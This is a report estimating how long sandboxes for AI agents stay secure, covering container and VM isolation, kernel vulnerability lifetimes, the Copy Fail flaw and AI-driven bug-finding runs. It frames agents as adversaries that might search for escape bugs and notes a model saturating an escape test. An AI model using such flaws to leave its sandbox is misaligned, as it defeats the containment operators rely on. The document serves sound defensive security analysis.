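# How Long a Sandbox Stays Secure When AI Agents Search for Its Flaws

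## Sandboxes, latent bugs and the question of time

A sandbox is an environment that lets a program run while keeping it from the rest of the machine and from the network. Web browsers, phones and cloud services have long used sandboxes to run untrusted code, and AI agents now belong in that category. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands to a computer. It writes files, installs packages and starts other programs, often with nobody watching each step. The sandbox is meant to let the agent do this work without giving it control of the host, which is the machine and operating system the sandbox runs on.

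*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents, treats the agent as the adversary, regardless of why it misbehaves. Hidden instructions in a web page may have misled it, or it may have made a dangerous mistake on its own. The sandbox must guard two borders. The border with the host protects the host's files and programs. The border with the network protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and other people's machines from attack. Testing laboratories need both protections. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, uses sandboxes to observe what agents can do without causing real-world harm, as its *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* explains. Many ordinary users work without a sandbox. Fewer than 40% of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey used one, though the sample was small and came largely from Prasakis's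 own contacts.

### Three kinds of sandbox

The kernel is the core of an operating system, the program that controls memory, files, devices and network connections. Other programs use these by making requests called system calls, and Linux offers about 350 of them. The kernel also keeps programs separate from one another, so a program that takes over the kernel controls the whole machine.

A container is a sandbox that shares the host's kernel. The kernel shows the program inside a restricted set of files, processes and network addresses, and limits its use of memory and processor time. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. Containers start quickly and add little overhead, but the boundary holds only if neither the software that sets up the container nor the part of the kernel that the program can reach has a usable flaw. That part of the kernel is large. *Blending Containers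 and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) found that Docker by default blocks only 44 of the roughly 350 system calls. The kernel also has no internal boundaries to confine the damage from a flaw in a rarely used part. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug affects every container on the machine, because they all depend on the same kernel.

An ordinary virtual machine (VM), or guest, has its own kernel. The program's system calls go to this kernel, so a flaw there gives the program control of the guest only. A hypervisor is the software that runs VMs and keeps them apart from the host. On Linux it usually consists of KVM and QEMU. KVM, a component of the host kernel, uses the processor's built-in support for virtualization to run the guest's instructions. QEMU, an ordinary program on the host, imitates the disks, network cards and other devices that the guest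 expects to find. The boundary holds only if KVM, QEMU and the processor are all free of usable flaws. That is less to rely on than the whole host kernel, but QEMU is still large. The lecture notes in MIT's *Containers and virtual machines* (2025) put it at 1.4 million lines of C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make.

The third kind is a minimal VM, or microVM, which keeps the separate kernel but removes most of the imitation hardware. The usual example is Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) built to run short jobs for many customers on the same machines. Brooker (2020), one of its engineers, writes that operators traditionally had to choose between virtualization, with strong security and high overhead, and containers, with weaker security and little overhead. Firecracker was an attempt to avoid that choice. According to AWS, it does not support graphics, direct access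 to hardware or most older devices. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* that it has 96% fewer lines of code than QEMU, which agrees with MIT's figure of about 50,000 lines. It is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Firecracker also runs on the host as a restricted process with access to only 36 system calls, so a flaw in Firecracker alone would not give an attacker control of the host. The sandbox's security still depends on KVM and the processor.

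A VM's security also depends on the quality of the host kernel, because running a VM still uses a lot of the kernel's code. Anjali and colleagues ran the same workloads on plain Linux, in a container and in a Firecracker VM, and counted how many distinct lines of the Linux kernel ran in each case. Out of about 806,000 lines, 63,163 ran for plain Linux, 90,595 for the container and 77,392 for Firecracker. These figures do not rank the platforms by risk, because an attacker cannot necessarily influence every line that runs, and Firecracker gives the guest a much narrower interface to the host.

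Other designs fall in between. Google's gVisor, for example, handles most of a container's system calls in a separate program, which makes only a limited set of its own calls to the host kernel, 53 to 68 in the versions Anjali and colleagues examined. Some sandboxes use no Docker-style container and instead have the host kernel enforce a policy on the agent. Prasakis considers it an open question how these compare with the rest, since the answer depends on the type of attack.

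Agents run in all of these. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that large providers typically rely on microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software and local developer tooling relies on Docker. Prasakis found that the sandboxes built into the main coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, depend on the host's kernel or a programming language's runtime. The commercial services E2B and Vercel Sandbox use Firecracker. Many agents therefore run behind the boundary that contains the most software.

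### The life of a vulnerability

NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) reproduces a definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in code or hardware that, when exploited, harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. An escape bug is a vulnerability that, alone or combined with others, lets a program inside a sandbox act on the host. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier that lets people confirm they are discussing the same flaw.

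*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) divides the life of a vulnerability into four phases. Phase 1 runs from the code change that introduced the flaw until somebody finds it. In phase 2, at least one party knows of the flaw but the public does not. Phase 3 runs from public disclosure to the release of a patch, a code change that removes the flaw. Phase 4 runs from that release until every affected host has installed the patch.

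Phase 4 has an extra step with Linux, because most users don't get the kernel directly from the developers who maintain it, known as "upstream". They get it from a distribution, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, which packages and tests the upstream code and ships updates on its own schedule. A flaw can therefore be fixed upstream but still present on nearly every machine in use.

The kernel flaw Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) went through all these stages in public. Most of the dates below come from UCLA's notice to its staff, *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), and the packaging date comes from Ubuntu's *USN-8277-1* (2026).

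| Stage | Copy Fail |
|---|---|
| Introduced | 2017 |
| Found | On or before 23 March 2026, when a researcher reported it to the kernel's security team |
| Fixed upstream | 1 April 2026 |
| CVE number assigned | 22 April 2026 |
| Disclosed | 29 April 2026 |
| Packaged by a distribution | 19 May 2026, for Ubuntu's 6.17 kernel |
| Installed on the host | When the administrator updates and restarts the machine |

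The fix came four weeks before the disclosure, not after it as in the textbook order, so there was no phase 3. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that this often happens when a finder reports a flaw privately. The upstream developers took only nine days to fix the flaw after receiving the report. Under their current rules, set out in *Security bugs* in the Linux kernel documentation, they can withhold a finished fix for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. These limits do not apply to Linux distributions. Ubuntu released its fixed packages 48 days after the upstream fix and 20 days after the disclosure.

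Those 20 days mattered because a working demonstration was public within 24 hours of disclosure, and UCLA's notice of 30 April already mentioned reports of attacks. *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)* (Stanescu, 2026) describes an Ubuntu stopgap from disclosure day that switched off the affected component. Ubuntu's automatic updates also install new packages within a day, but a machine keeps running the old kernel until someone restarts it. The patch window, W, is the time from when a flaw or its fix becomes public to when the host runs the fix.

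Copy Fail's effect on a sandbox depended on the type of sandbox. Containers share the host's kernel, where the flaw was, and UCLA's notice lists container escape among the flaw's effects. Stanescu was more guarded, writing that it "may facilitate" escape and that nobody had yet published a demonstration. In a VM, the same flaw in the guest's kernel would have given a program control of the guest.

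Two of the dates in the table are less certain than they look, including the year of introduction. Help Net Security's *Nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw enables reliable local privilege escalation* traces Copy Fail to three changes, each reasonable on its own, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Alexopoulos and colleagues define code lifetime as the time from the change that introduced a vulnerability to the change that fixed it, and they count from the earliest change if several contributed. If all three changes contributed to Copy Fail, it existed for about 15 years rather than nine. Both figures are well above the average of around four years that they measured across 11 projects.

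The other date, the date of discovery, is harder to establish because the public record shows when someone told the maintainers about the flaw, but not whether anyone had found it earlier and kept quiet. Until the maintainers learn of it, a vulnerability is latent, meaning it is present in the code but unknown to anyone who would fix it. Security researchers call it a zero-day because the maintainers have had no days to prepare a fix. Copy Fail was a zero-day for at least nine years, whether or not anyone was exploiting it.

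CVE lists do not fill this gap, because a count of kernel CVEs is a poor estimate of the number of escape bugs. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the kernel's developers normally assign a CVE number only after a fix has reached a stable version, so their list contains almost no latent bugs. Almost any kernel bug might turn out to affect security, so they also assign a number to any bug fix they identify as possibly relevant to security, and they warn that many of these CVEs are irrelevant to any particular system.

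### Three causes of failure

The simplest way for a sandbox to fail is wrong configuration. Even if all the software is sound, the operator may have started the container with more rights than it needs or left a management service within its reach. NIST lists six parts of a container deployment that need securing, from the hardware and the host's operating system to the tool that schedules containers across machines. The Linux kernel's developers leave much of this to others. According to *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, distributions bring their own presets and administrators may have to adjust them. Specialists make mistakes too, and Marchand and colleagues discovered four unintended ways out of their own set-up while developing a test of container escape for AISI.

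A configuration error is there from the first day, so the only delay is the time the agent needs to notice it, which can be short. The team estimated that a security professional would need less than half an hour for the easier tasks in the same test, many of which involve configuration errors. The operator can look for the same errors beforehand, with about the same effort, and remove them.

The operator's exposure to a known but unpatched flaw, by contrast, begins on a public date, after which the agent, or whoever directs it, can learn of the flaw by reading. This exposure lasts for W, until the operator patches the host. Both dates are observable, and the operator controls the second. It would be unwise to assume that agents will fail to use published flaws, since Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has already saturated the public version of the escape test, which consists entirely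 of known weaknesses.

The remaining cause is a latent flaw, which follows no fixed timetable. An operator can configure everything correctly, install every patch on the day it appears, and still run a sandbox with an escape bug in it. How long the sandbox lasts then depends on how many such bugs the software contains, how hard they are to find, and how hard someone is looking. Copy Fail was in a heavily used kernel for years before a researcher at the security company Theori reported it. According to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, Theori's AI-assisted scanning tool played a part in the search.

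Latent flaws are also by far the hardest of the three to measure. An operator can audit a configuration and look up a patch, but a search that finds no escape bug doesn't prove that none exists. Marchand and colleagues deliberately left zero-days out of their test, calling them "an open-ended, shifting target" that would spoil a controlled measurement. Historical rates of discovery also depend on how much people were searching at the time. According to MIT's notes, new kernel flaws of the relevant type appear every year, while flaws that let a program out of a VM turn up less than once a year. If search effort grows a hundredfold, those rates may be a bad guide to the next year.

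### The question

Suppose a given number of copies of a particular AI model, with a given computation budget, search for flaws in a particular sandbox that is correctly configured and promptly patched. Let T be the time from the start of the search until it finds the first usable escape bug. A flaw is not usable if it is in a part of the kernel that the sandbox does not expose, or if it only crashes the machine. The finding rate, g, is the expected number of usable escape bugs the search finds per unit of time. How long is T likely to be?

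A developer who claims that an agent is contained needs to know how long the chance of failure stays acceptably low. If the developer accepts a chance p, say 1%, the assurance lifespan is the longest time t for which the chance of failure by t, from any of the three causes, is at most p. It will normally be far shorter than the average value of T, because even a small chance that the search finds a flaw early can exceed 1%.

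An estimate of how long a sandbox stays secure needs to account for searching done before the sandbox starts. Linux, QEMU and Firecracker are public code, so a search for their flaws can begin long before then. Restarting the sandbox does not erase what a searcher already knows. Updates can raise or lower the odds of finding a flaw, since a release that removes some flaws also adds new code, which may contain others. Nothing alerts a developer when someone finds a latent flaw, so the developer may keep relying on a claim of containment after it has stopped being true.

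Nobody can measure g directly from the sandbox. The nearest public evidence is the record of flaws that people eventually found, and the oldest part of that record is the dates when those flaws were introduced into the code and removed.

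## How long vulnerabilities survive in mature code

A vulnerability's code lifetime runs from the date it was introduced to the date it was fixed. The fix date is usually easy to find, because version-control systems such as git record the date of every change, and developers often mention the CVE number or bug report in the fix. The introduction date is much harder to find, because nobody labels a change as the one that created a flaw. Someone has to work it out from the fix, which is hardly practical by hand for thousands of flaws.

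A code lifetime also includes the time maintainers take to write a fix and any time a finder kept the flaw private. RAND, a research organisation, estimated that this private period averaged 6.9 years for one collection of zero-days.

### Dating a flaw from its fix

Alexopoulos and colleagues start from git's "blame" command, which shows which change last touched each line of code. Running it on the lines that a fix alters, and on some of the lines around them, gives a set of earlier changes, one of which probably introduced the flaw. Earlier researchers had tried to identify which one. One method chose the most recent candidate, which gives a lower bound on the flaw's lifetime. For flaws whose origin was already known, its estimates were 347 days too short on average. Another method chose the candidate that the most lines traced back to. Its inventors had reported 96% accuracy, but Alexopoulos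 and colleagues measured about 40%.

The newer method gives up on naming the guilty change and estimates only the date. If the fix points b₁ times to a change made on date d₁, b₂ times to a change made on date d₂, and so on, the estimate is the weighted average

d = (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …).

If three lines point to a change from March 2012 and one line points to a change from March 2016, the estimate is March 2013.

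Alexopoulos and colleagues checked the method's estimates against 1,171 vulnerabilities with a known origin: 885 in Linux, 226 in Chromium (the code behind Google Chrome) and 60 in the Apache web server. The true mean lifetime was 1,248 days, and the estimates were 117 days too long on average. The method is nearly useless for a single flaw because its errors have a standard deviation of more than 900 days. But the errors fall about equally on both sides, so they largely cancel in an average. Ignoring the small overall bias, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 395 days for an average over 20 flaws and 176 days for an average over 100. The team reports only averages over at least 20 flaws.

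They then collected 5,914 CVEs with a known fix from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, and obtained a lifetime for 5,436 of them. The overall mean was 1,501 days (4.1 years), or 5.3 years when each project was given equal weight.

| Project | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
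| QEMU | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Tcpdump (network analysis tool) | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All 11 projects | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Vulnerabilities last almost equally long in the Linux kernel and QEMU, which isolate containers and ordinary VMs respectively. Their shorter lifetimes in Chromium may reflect better security work, but may also reflect how quickly its developers replace code, since rewriting the lines around a flaw also removes it.

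Other studies measure a vulnerability's lifetime between different events. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) counted from the release of the first affected version to the release of the patched one, because attackers can only exploit code that has reached users. The median across 201 flaws in three cryptographic libraries was 4.2 years, with medians of 1.7 years for GnuTLS, 4.1 for OpenSSL and 12.4 for Mozilla's NSS. The table lists 6.9 years for OpenSSL, so the choice of method and sample can change a median by years.

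Security notices that list "version X and earlier" as affected are a common source of error. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) read such notices literally, counting every earlier version as affected, and estimated that a typical flaw in an open-source package went undetected for 218 weeks, just over four years. A footnote in the report says this is probably an overestimate. Blessing and colleagues reviewed notices of this kind by hand, found the literal reading almost always wrong, and avoided software whose notices consistently used this wording.

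The most recent figures for Linux show longer lifetimes. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) studied 6,464 CVEs issued since February 2024, when the kernel's developers took over the numbering. They looked at six long-term branches (older versions that still receive fixes) and counted a flaw separately for each kernel version it affected. The median time from introduction to fix was 5.4 years, ranging from 3.0 in the newest branch to 7.3 in the oldest. They conclude that fixes reach old branches later, but some of the difference is unavoidable. The oldest branch dates from 2019, so most flaws its maintainers fixed in 2025 were already more than five years old, however fast they worked.

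In the same data, severity made almost no difference to how long flaws survived. Flaws rated critical lasted a median of 5.8 years and those rated low 4.3, though both groups were small. GitHub, by contrast, found that critical flaws in packages were discovered sooner. For the kernel at least, there is little reason to expect the flaws most useful for an escape to be removed first.

### What a constant hazard implies

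The hazard, h, is the rate at which flaws that are still in the code get found and fixed. If it stays the same throughout a flaw's life, the share of flaws that survive to age t is

S(t) = e^(−ht).

The mean lifetime is then 1/h, and the half-life, the age by which half the flaws are gone, is ln 2/h, or about 0.69/h. A mean of four years implies a hazard of 1/4 a year and a half-life of 2.8 years. About 22% of the remaining flaws disappear each year, and 8% remain after ten years. About one flaw in ten would last at least nine years, so Copy Fail's age is unusual but not extreme.

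If the hazard rate is constant, a flaw that has been in the kernel for ten years is as likely to be removed in the next twelve months as one introduced yesterday.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that this curve fits their data well. At nine points across the distribution, the predicted and observed shares differed by at most 2.5 percentage points. The fit is excellent up to 4,200 days, which covers 94% of the flaws, and good until about 5,000 days. Past 6,000 days, the curve predicts more flaws than they observed, because much of the code is too young to contain flaws that old. They interpret this result as a sign that all the vulnerabilities in a project are about equally hard to find and are discovered in random order.

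The hazard may be less constant than it appears in the pooled data. With a constant hazard, the median lifetime should be 69% of the mean. The ratio is 72% for the pooled data, but 89% for QEMU and 96% for OpenSSL, so the smooth overall curve comes partly from mixing projects that do not follow it closely.

Growth also distorts the estimate, because young flaws are over-represented among the fixes in a growing project. If the number of new flaws grows at a rate r, the mean age at fixing is 1/(h + r) instead of 1/h, where h is the hazard. With growth of 5% a year, an observed mean of four years would imply a hazard of 0.20 and a true mean of five years.

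The four-year mean also doesn't measure how long a sandbox stays secure, because the hazard applies to each flaw separately. If software had 20 latent flaws, each with a hazard of 1/4 per year, somebody would find one about every ten weeks.

### A test on all kernel bugs

Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, provides a much larger dataset as a check. Kernel developers often add a "Fixes:" tag to a fix to name the change that introduced the bug, so the blame method is unnecessary. Qu collected every such tag since the kernel moved to git in 2005, which gave 125,183 pairs of bug and fix. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years, the median was 0.7 years, and the oldest bug had lasted 20.7 years.

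The records cover bugs of every kind, and only 158 have a CVE number. The article sometimes calls the bugs vulnerabilities, which is an overstatement because many would at worst leak memory or crash the machine.

If the hazard were constant, a mean survival time of 2.1 years would imply a median of about 1.5 years, twice the actual median. The other figures differ from a constant hazard in the same way.

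| | Kernel bugs | One constant hazard | Mix of two hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lifetime | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.3 years |
| Median lifetime | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 0.8 years |
| Fixed within a year | 57% | 38% | 54% |
| Older than 5 years when fixed | 13.5% | 9.2% | 14.3% |
| Older than 10 years when fixed | 4.2% | 0.9% | 4.1% |

Far more bugs disappear early, and more than four times as many last beyond ten years, than the single curve predicts. Qu's shares correspond to a yearly hazard of about 0.84 in a bug's first year, 0.29 between the first and fifth years, and 0.23 between the fifth and tenth. After the first year, the hazard is close to the 1/4 from the CVE data.

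The CVE data probably leave out bugs that were found soon after they were introduced. Alexopoulos and colleagues mention that many bugs never get a CVE number because developers fix them before the next release. With those bugs excluded, the two studies agree more closely than their averages for Linux (4.7 and 2.1 years) suggest.

The last column of the table illustrates how such a pattern can arise. It assumes that half of all new bugs are easy to find, with a hazard of 2 a year and a mean lifetime of six months, and that the other half are hard to find, with a hazard of 1/4 a year and a mean lifetime of four years. Other mixtures would fit about as well, but they too would need some bugs that are much harder to find than others.

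Hard bugs stay in the code eight times as long as easy ones, so although they are only half of new bugs, they make up almost 90% of the bugs present at any moment. A kernel component with no reported vulnerabilities for years may have lost only its easy bugs. A bug's long survival is a reason to expect that it will continue to survive the usual search methods, but it is much weaker evidence that the bug will survive a new one.

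Qu's breakdown by part of the kernel is consistent with this. Bugs lasted an average of 4.2 years in the drivers for CAN, a network used in cars and industrial machines, and 4.0 years in SCTP, a little-used internet protocol. The average was 1.4 years for graphics and 1.1 years for BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Qu says this is because few people test the niche protocols, while graphics and BPF have dedicated automatic testing.

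Lifetimes in Qu's data also varied by type of bug. Race conditions, errors that appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way, lasted 5.1 years on average, compared with 2.2 years for attempts to use an empty pointer. Alexopoulos and colleagues, however, found no statistically significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, because timing errors also had the longest mean lifetime in the Alexopoulos Linux data, at 5.2 years, but with far fewer cases, so the difference could easily have been chance. Qu's classification is also rough, since it relies on keywords in the developers' messages.

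A flaw can last for years without being subtle. A fix for another bug introduced one into the kernel's packet-filtering code in August 2006, and it remained until August 2025. The developer who fixed it reproduced it by running one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes. Qu supposes that nobody had run that sequence in two decades.

### What the averages leave out

These figures cover only flaws that have been found. Undiscovered flaws have no recorded lifetime, so the true average must be longer, but nobody can calculate how much longer from the fixes alone. Flaws with a 1% chance of being found each year, for example, would barely show up in any of these datasets, however many existed.

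This affects recent years most. When Qu groups the bugs by the year they entered the kernel, the mean lifetime falls from 9.9 years for 2010 to 3.9 for 2014, 1.7 for 2018 and 0.8 for 2022. But a bug from 2022 could be at most four years old when the study ended in January 2026. Statisticians call it right-censoring when observation stops before the event has happened in every case. The usual remedy is to include the open cases in the calculation for as long as they were observed. Przymus and colleagues do this for known flaws that a branch has not yet fixed, but nobody can do it for flaws that haven't been discovered.

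Qu acknowledges the censoring and prefers to compare the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 0% for 2010 to 31%, 54% and 69% for the three later years. Qu credits better automatic testing and more reviewers. Some of that progress is probably real, but the first and last figures are unreliable. The 69% is a share of the 2022 bugs found so far, and it will fall as more are found. The 0% is hard to believe, since it would mean that developers fixed none of the 1,033 bugs from 2010 within a year. More likely, hardly anyone used the tag at the time, so the bugs that people fixed promptly are missing from the data. Over the whole period, only about 28% of the changes that mention a fix carry the tag.

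Linux flaws from before April 2005 are also hard to date, because Linus Torvalds moved the code to git that month without its earlier history. They all appear to date from the move. Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded such cases from their set of known origins. Przymus and colleagues note that many kernel CVEs trace back to the move, and they treat all their dates of introduction as approximate. They also point out that maintainers often combine many small changes into one before accepting it, which makes it harder to tell when a flaw arose.

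### Fixed vulnerabilities are getting older

The flaws that developers fix have been getting older on average, though they should be getting younger if developers were steadily clearing out the old ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the mean lifetime of the flaws fixed each year rose by 43 days a year. Among Linux flaws of known origin, it rose by 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020. Four of the 11 projects, including Firefox, showed no particular trend, and none showed a clear fall.

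*Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025) reports a steeper rise in vulnerability lifespan for packages in languages such as Python, Java and Rust, from 1,056 to 1,956 days over roughly eight years. The study measured lifespan from release to release and left out C and C++, so its figures do not cover kernels or hypervisors.

Vulnerabilities found in older projects tend to be older, partly because a five-year-old project cannot contain a ten-year-old flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues consider two further explanations. Developers may be creating fewer new flaws, so that old ones make up more of what remains, or they may be creating flaws as fast as ever while the code around them ages. If developers were creating fewer flaws, young flaws would become scarce and the shape of the age distribution would change. The distribution stayed exponential and only stretched, which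 favours the second explanation. GitHub reached a similar result by running the same automatic checker over five years of changes to several thousand projects. A line of code written in 2020 was as likely to set off a warning as one from 2016.

Encouragingly, vulnerabilities are younger on average than the code around them, and in Chromium the gap has widened. Alexopoulos and colleagues think parts of the code may be maturing, which would eventually leave few flaws in code older than a certain age. They suggest repeating the measurement in some years to check.

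The closest precedent in this record for a sudden arrival of machine searchers is the spread of fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random or semi-random input and watch for crashes. Modern fuzzers came into wide use on open-source code around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the mean lifetime of flaws to jump while fuzzers found old ones, then drop once they were catching new ones early. They compared memory errors in Linux, the natural target of fuzzing, with all other flaws, and found that the mean lifetimes of both groups rose together, without the expected jump or drop.

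Their explanation is that fuzzing a kernel is never finished. One researcher found a batch of vulnerabilities in the code for USB devices in 2017 and another batch in 2019, and a different team then found more with a new technique. Missing data could also hide an effect of fuzzing. Syzkaller, the main kernel fuzzer, had led to more than 3,000 fixes, but most of those bugs never received a CVE number and so do not count in the averages.

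### From human search to machine search

A flaw's hazard depends on the searchers as well as on the flaw. The figure of 1/4 a year reflects the combined work of maintainers, researchers, companies and their tools on these projects over about two decades. If a new group of searchers multiplied that effort by k and searched in the same way, the hazard would become k/4 a year and the half-life 2.8/k years. At ten times the effort, half of the flaws would be gone in a little over three months.

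AI agents may not search the way people do. If they can find hard flaws about as readily as easy ones, most of the flaws they find will be hard ones, because those are the majority in the code, and many will be old.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counted vulnerabilities that were at least ten years old and rated high or critical in the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. Between July and October 2026, such flaws appeared in the public record 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. In 2026, an AI tool found GhostLock, a Linux flaw that had been there for about 15 years (Whittaker, 2026, *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*). OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that a single automated run found 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take over a Linux machine.

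Most of the rise in old flaws followed the rise in reports of flaws of every age. The share of old flaws is better evidence that the new searchers find flaws their predecessors missed, and it grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points among flaws of known age. The evidence is also patchy, because Lbath and colleagues know the age of most kernel flaws but of only 2 to 3% of the others, and few records include the tool that found the flaw. They see no sign that the supply of old flaws is running out in the code they could date, though they cite an earlier study that observed a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits.

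A flaw's age is not a measure of the skill needed to find it, because a flaw can last either because it is hard to see or because nobody looked. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that age is almost no help in judging a find, since a twenty-year-old error may be in code that no attacker can reach. The same paper adds that private groups have searched mature code for more than two decades, so an old flaw may already have been known. The hazard of a first discovery by anyone is therefore higher than 1/4.

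For a particular group of agents, however, the figure could be lower or higher than 1/4. A few agents on a small budget may search less than the whole security community did, and a large fleet may search far more. The lifetimes provide a baseline, but k has to be measured from what the agents find.

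## How fast AI agents now find vulnerabilities

Suppose a group of agents searches one codebase for D days, spends C dollars on computation and finds n distinct flaws. Its discovery rate is n/D per day and n/C per dollar. People usually quote the rate per dollar as a cost per flaw, C/n. The rate per codebase is n, the number of flaws found by a search of that size in that code.

These rates can move apart. The daily rate is the daily spending multiplied by the rate per dollar:

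n/D = (C/D) × (n/C).

A laboratory that runs twice as many agents for half as long doubles its daily rate but finds no more flaws per dollar. The rate per dollar rises when models improve or computation gets cheaper, and falls when only flaws that are hard to find remain. Whatever the budget, agents cannot find more flaws in a codebase than it contains. The number they find also varies so much between projects that a total across thousands of them is a poor guide to any one. An agent trying to leave a sandbox can use only flaws in the software that the sandbox depends on, so the finding rate g counts only those.

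### The Linux kernel, from one flaw to hundreds

In 2025, AI systems found flaws singly or in small batches, and a single flaw could merit an article. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes how OpenAI's o3 model found a zero-day in ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel. The model was used through the ordinary programming interface without tools, so it could not run the code. In August, entrants in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found 18 real flaws in open-source software, as well as 54 that the organisers had planted. The same month, Google announced the first 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, its bug-hunting agent.

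AI helped researchers find Linux kernel flaws faster in 2026. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's coding agent to find several kernel flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network. He had never found one before. The AI-assisted search that uncovered Copy Fail took "about an hour", according to The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”*.

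OpenAI then began to search the kernel systematically. *Patch the Planet* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by June the model GPT-5.5-Cyber had gone through more than 30 million lines of kernel code and flagged hundreds of possible security issues. The model had also written 24 working exploits (programs that make use of a flaw) for local privilege escalation, which lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. A July run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found and exploited 166 distinct privilege-escalation flaws. An October run with an unreleased model found 948.

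In the October run, which OpenAI published on 4 November, "scout" and "analyst" agents looked for possible flaws. Later stages tried to reproduce each one, tested whether an attacker could exploit it and wrote a patch. The tests ran in virtual machines with a standard Linux distribution and its usual protections switched on. The counts below come from Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). The last column divides the cost of the whole run, about $1.21 million, by each count.

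| Stage of the October run | Count | Run's cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 | $525 |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724 | $703 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 | $1,037 |
| Distinct privilege-escalation flaws | 948 | $1,279 |

This run cost $525 per candidate flaw, or $1,279 per flaw counting only distinct flaws with working exploits. The higher figure is more useful because it excludes the 59% of candidates that were duplicates or lacked a working exploit.

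The run and its analysis took ten days, which works out to about 95 distinct flaws a day. That rate depends partly on budget, since agents can search different parts of the kernel at the same time, so the cost per flaw is a better comparison with July.

| | July 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws | 166 | 948 | 5.7 times as many |
| Cost of the run | $513,690 | about $1.21 million | 2.4 times as much |
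| Cost per flaw | about $3,090 | $1,279 | 59% lower |

Spending and the number of flaws found per dollar each rose 2.4-fold, which together give the 5.7-fold increase. Comparing only the totals would therefore overstate how much the technology improved, because part of the growth came from a larger budget. However, the October model had a harder task in one respect, because kernel developers had spent three more months fixing flaws. It is unclear whether such fixing will eventually leave few flaws to find, because developers also add new code.

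At its average cost per flaw, the October run would have found about 400 flaws with July's budget. It might have found more, because a search tends to find the easier flaws first, so each dollar finds fewer flaws as the search goes on. OpenAI concludes that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, but improvements to the surrounding software could also increase the number found, and the two totals aren't enough to distinguish these effects.

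The $1,279 also covers some work that a person or agent trying to break in would not need, such as writing patches, but it excludes the time researchers spend reviewing the results before sending them to the kernel's maintainers. By the end of the ten days, the kernel already had fixes for 61 of the flaws, some of which its developers had made independently.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's main results from early 2026 cover many projects. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had not specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a project and its source code in a container with no internet access and telling the model, in a single paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the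 program to test the guess. Its final output was either a report or a statement that it had found nothing.

The team gave each copy of the model a different file so that hundreds of copies wouldn't find the same flaw. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the copies started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention.

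The oldest flaw Carlini and colleagues had found was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine from across the network. At a constant hazard of 1/4 a year, only about one flaw in 850 lasts that long. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. The underlying mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when a developer reorganised the code. FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs, so this flaw had survived a great deal of automatic testing as well as human review. The researchers think it would be hard to exploit.

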